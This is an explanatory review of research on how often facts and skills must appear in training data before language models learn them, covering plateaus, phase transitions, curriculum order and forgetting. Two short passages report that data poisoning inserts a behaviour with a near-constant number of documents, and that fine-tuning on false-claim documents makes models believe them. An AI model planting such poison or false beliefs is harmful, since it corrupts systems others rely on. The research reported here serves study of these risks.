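Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, did find a long period without improvement. They trained a 44-million-parameter transformer from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. The model quickly learned how common each answer was. Its loss then stayed at the level expected without information about any individual, before gradually falling as the model learned each person's attributes.

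Doubling the number of people halved how often each one appeared and made the plateau last nearly twice as long. The plateau therefore ended after about the same number of biographies per person, as expected if τ is fixed. But during the plateau, the model mainly acquired a shared ability to recall facts. The plateau disappeared when the researchers restarted training with the attention patterns of an already trained copy. An answer token in these biographies is thus polygenic, because predicting it requires both the recall circuit and the particular fact.

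When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau became shorter, because the model could build the circuit from the common cases. The plateau was shortest when frequency fell with rank as a power law with an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8. The model then took longest to learn about the rarest people, so the researchers also tried training it on a small group first and then on everyone equally. For large populations, this increased how much the model knew at the end, even though most people appeared fewer times.

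### When more exposures don't help

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report the most abrupt changes, in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed synthetic biographies with web text and trained models with the Pythia architecture, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With the mixture fixed, small models recalled almost nothing from the biographies, while models above a critical size recalled more than 60% of the facts. Increasing the biographies' share of the text had a similar effect when model size was fixed. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the facts at a 30% share and about 80% of them at a 40% share. The transition also appeared in the loss, so it wasn't an artifact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

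The number of exposures alone can't explain these results. When biographies made up 40% of the training tokens, a 70-million-parameter model had begun to recall them after 32 billion tokens, having seen each of the 320,000 biographies about 400 times. When they made up 20%, it still recalled almost nothing after 512 billion tokens, though it had seen each one about 3,000 times. Above a share of about 40%, the training time needed was inversely proportional to the share, as the τ rule predicts. Below that, it grew much faster as the share fell.

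Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model minimizes its mean loss by storing whatever reduces it most per unit of capacity. If each biography is too rare, storing regularities in the web text lowers the mean loss more. Their theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls with model size M as M^(−(α+1)), where α is the exponent for loss on the web text.

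The quanta theory makes the same prediction from its own assumptions about use frequency and capacity. To test the formula, Gu's group gave different biographies different frequencies. The predicted exponent was 1.28 and the measured one was 1.15, which means that doubling a model's size lowered the threshold frequency by a factor of about 2.2. This supports the theory's account of capacity but isn't distinctive evidence for quanta, because Gu's group did not assume that web text breaks down into discrete skills.

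The transition was also abrupt because all the biographies in the main experiments were equally common and similar in form, so they became worth storing at about the same point. A jump in the number of facts a model knows doesn't show that it learns any one of them suddenly. Gu's group expect transitions to be less visible in more varied text.

They also showed that how often each fact appears matters, not just the share of training data made up of biographies. Discarding 44% of the biographies so that the rest appeared more often raised a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to about 40%, but discarding only 37.5% left it near zero.

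### No fixed number of examples

Other experiments suggest that the number of times something appears in training matters more than its share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned an inserted behaviour from a nearly constant number of documents, regardless of how much other text they trained on. Model capacity may explain why this differs from the biography results, since one behaviour takes up far less of it than hundreds of thousands of biographies.

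Even where the number of presentations matters, the number needed varies between items. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), models memorised sequences whose frequency was inversely proportional to their rank. In 12-layer models, the number of presentations needed fell as rank^(−0.7). A sequence one tenth as common therefore needed only about a fifth as many presentations, and took twice as long to learn instead of ten times as long. After a switch to new sequences, models needed fewer presentations at the same rank, which suggests they had become better at memorising. Hoyeon Chang's group saw no such improvement between OLMo checkpoints at 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, so the improvement may happen mainly early in training.

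A model's existing beliefs also affect how many documents it needs to adopt a new claim. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models were trained further on documents that presented false claims as true. The models typically began to believe the claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims required more.

It can be unclear which exposures to count. In their main experiment, Gaber and colleagues trained models on English and Arabic together. An exposure to a fact in one language was worth only about 1% as much as an exposure in the language of the test, and the figure was just 5.9% at 7 billion parameters. Transfer was no better between two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens. A single fact, as a person would count it, thus behaved almost like two quanta, each with its own use frequency.

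### From facts to skills

Few experiments have changed how often a skill appears in training data, and most of those used small models or artificial tasks. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced documents about slopes with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. They saw the same kind of transitions when they varied model size and when they varied the share of mathematical text. There are about 99 million possible questions of this type, so memorising individual answers probably doesn't explain the results.

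Chan and colleagues trained 163-million-parameter models on web text that included a small proportion of sentences comparing two countries or people. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the text, the models never learned to compare the actual values. At 0.1% they began to do so around step 2,500, and at 1% within the first 1,000 steps. The researchers describe this as a critical density. But if learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, the models trained on 0.01% would have needed about 25,000 steps, so their training may have ended too soon.

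They also made all the countries about equally common in both the web text and the comparisons. The models then learned the correct method earlier, whereas even frequencies had lengthened the plateau in Zucchet's experiments. In the comparison task, uneven frequencies encourage models to choose the more familiar name.

Two studies tested models after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, taught 100-million-parameter models arithmetic through one kind of story and varied how often simple problems appeared in a second kind. Reinforcement learning transferred the skill to the second kind when it made up 1% of the original training data, but not at 0% or 0.1%. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), models scored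 0% on combining two operations when trained on them only separately, and 75% when 2.5% of the training data included combinations. The percentages tested in each study are too far apart to show whether performance jumps at a sharp threshold or rises steeply but continuously.

Model size can affect how well a model learns a skill, even when the number of examples is the same. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replaced 0.09% of four models' training data with 500,000 synthetic mathematics problems. The model with about 1.5 billion parameters solved 79% of two-step problems, compared with 16% for a similar model trained without the synthetic problems. The smallest model, with 179 million parameters, did poorly even on the easiest problems.

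Studies of grammar provide some evidence from more natural text. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) removed chosen verbs from BERT's training text and put them back at set frequencies, to separate the effect of how common a verb form is from the effect of how common it is relative to its alternative. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) made similar changes to study English verbs that resist the passive, such as "last" in "the meeting lasted an hour". The relative frequency of active and passive sentences causally affected whether models learned these exceptions. For this kind of skill, the proportion of examples of each form matters as well as the total number.

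Difficulty can also set the order of learning when frequency is equal. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on an artificial task with ten equally common levels of difficulty, and it learned the easy levels first. Its mean loss fell almost in a straight line, with no clear power law.

The slope experiment suggests that critical model sizes and data shares exist for simple algorithms as well as for facts. The thresholds probably differ, because every new fact needs some storage, while one mechanism can find the slope between any two points. Consistent with this, *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) reports that answering knowledge questions depends more on model capacity than writing code does, even after changes to the data mixture. Zucchet's plateau also fits the pattern seen with induction heads, in which a skill that needs a new circuit improves little for a long time. Nobody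 has yet measured a threshold for more abstract skills in a large model trained on ordinary text.

### The same text in a different order

Researchers can also keep every frequency the same and change when the examples appear. Suppose a training set contains 3,000 examples of a skill and τ is 1,000. If all of them are in the first tenth of the text, the skill is ten times as common there as it would be in a random order, and the model learns it early. The remaining nine tenths contain no examples of the skill. In a theory without forgetting, the order affects when the model learns the skill but not whether it has the skill at the end of training.

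In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on the same 300 billion tokens in several orders. Compared with a random order, going from text with rare words to text with common ones lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at most", by about 14 percentage points on average. It also lowered accuracy on two other grammatical constructions by 3 or 4 points. An order based on the variety of verbs improved accuracy on a few constructions. Neither order improved grammatical skills overall.

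For the smallest model, the researchers also compared weight statistics during training. The model went through the same broad phases under every order, but the time it spent in each phase differed. These phases are much coarser than individual skills, so the result doesn't show that the models learned the same quanta in the same sequence.

Sorting by word frequency also changed the kind of text the models were trained on at each stage, with computer code concentrated near the beginning and general web pages near the end. The losses in grammar may therefore come from training on ordinary prose later, rather than from word frequency itself.

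### Forgetting

Models forget facts more than the simple theory predicts. In the *LMEnt* experiments, models forgot even some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times in the previous 20,000 steps. Bordt and Pawelczyk added benchmark questions with their answers early in training. The resulting advantage on those questions shrank substantially later, although some of it remained for questions repeated 144 times.

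Another of their experiments treats knowledge as something that training has to maintain. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability their main model gave to facts from four invented texts. It inserted more paraphrases if the probability was below a slowly rising target and fewer if it was above. The probability fluctuated but stayed fairly close to the target, and by the end the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The program had inserted 26 million tokens, or about 0.003% of the training data per text. That figure is the amount of data used to reach and maintain a certain probability, so it isn't a value of τ.

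Common skills may seem permanent only because models never train for long without seeing examples of them. For a rare fact, the gain from each exposure might balance the forgetting between exposures, keeping the probability the model assigns to the fact at an intermediate level indefinitely. Whether the fact counted as learned would then depend on the cutoff researchers chose.

The distinction between learned and not learned fits shared mechanisms better than individual facts. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on facts about new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so the circuit for recalling facts remained even though the new training overwrote the facts.
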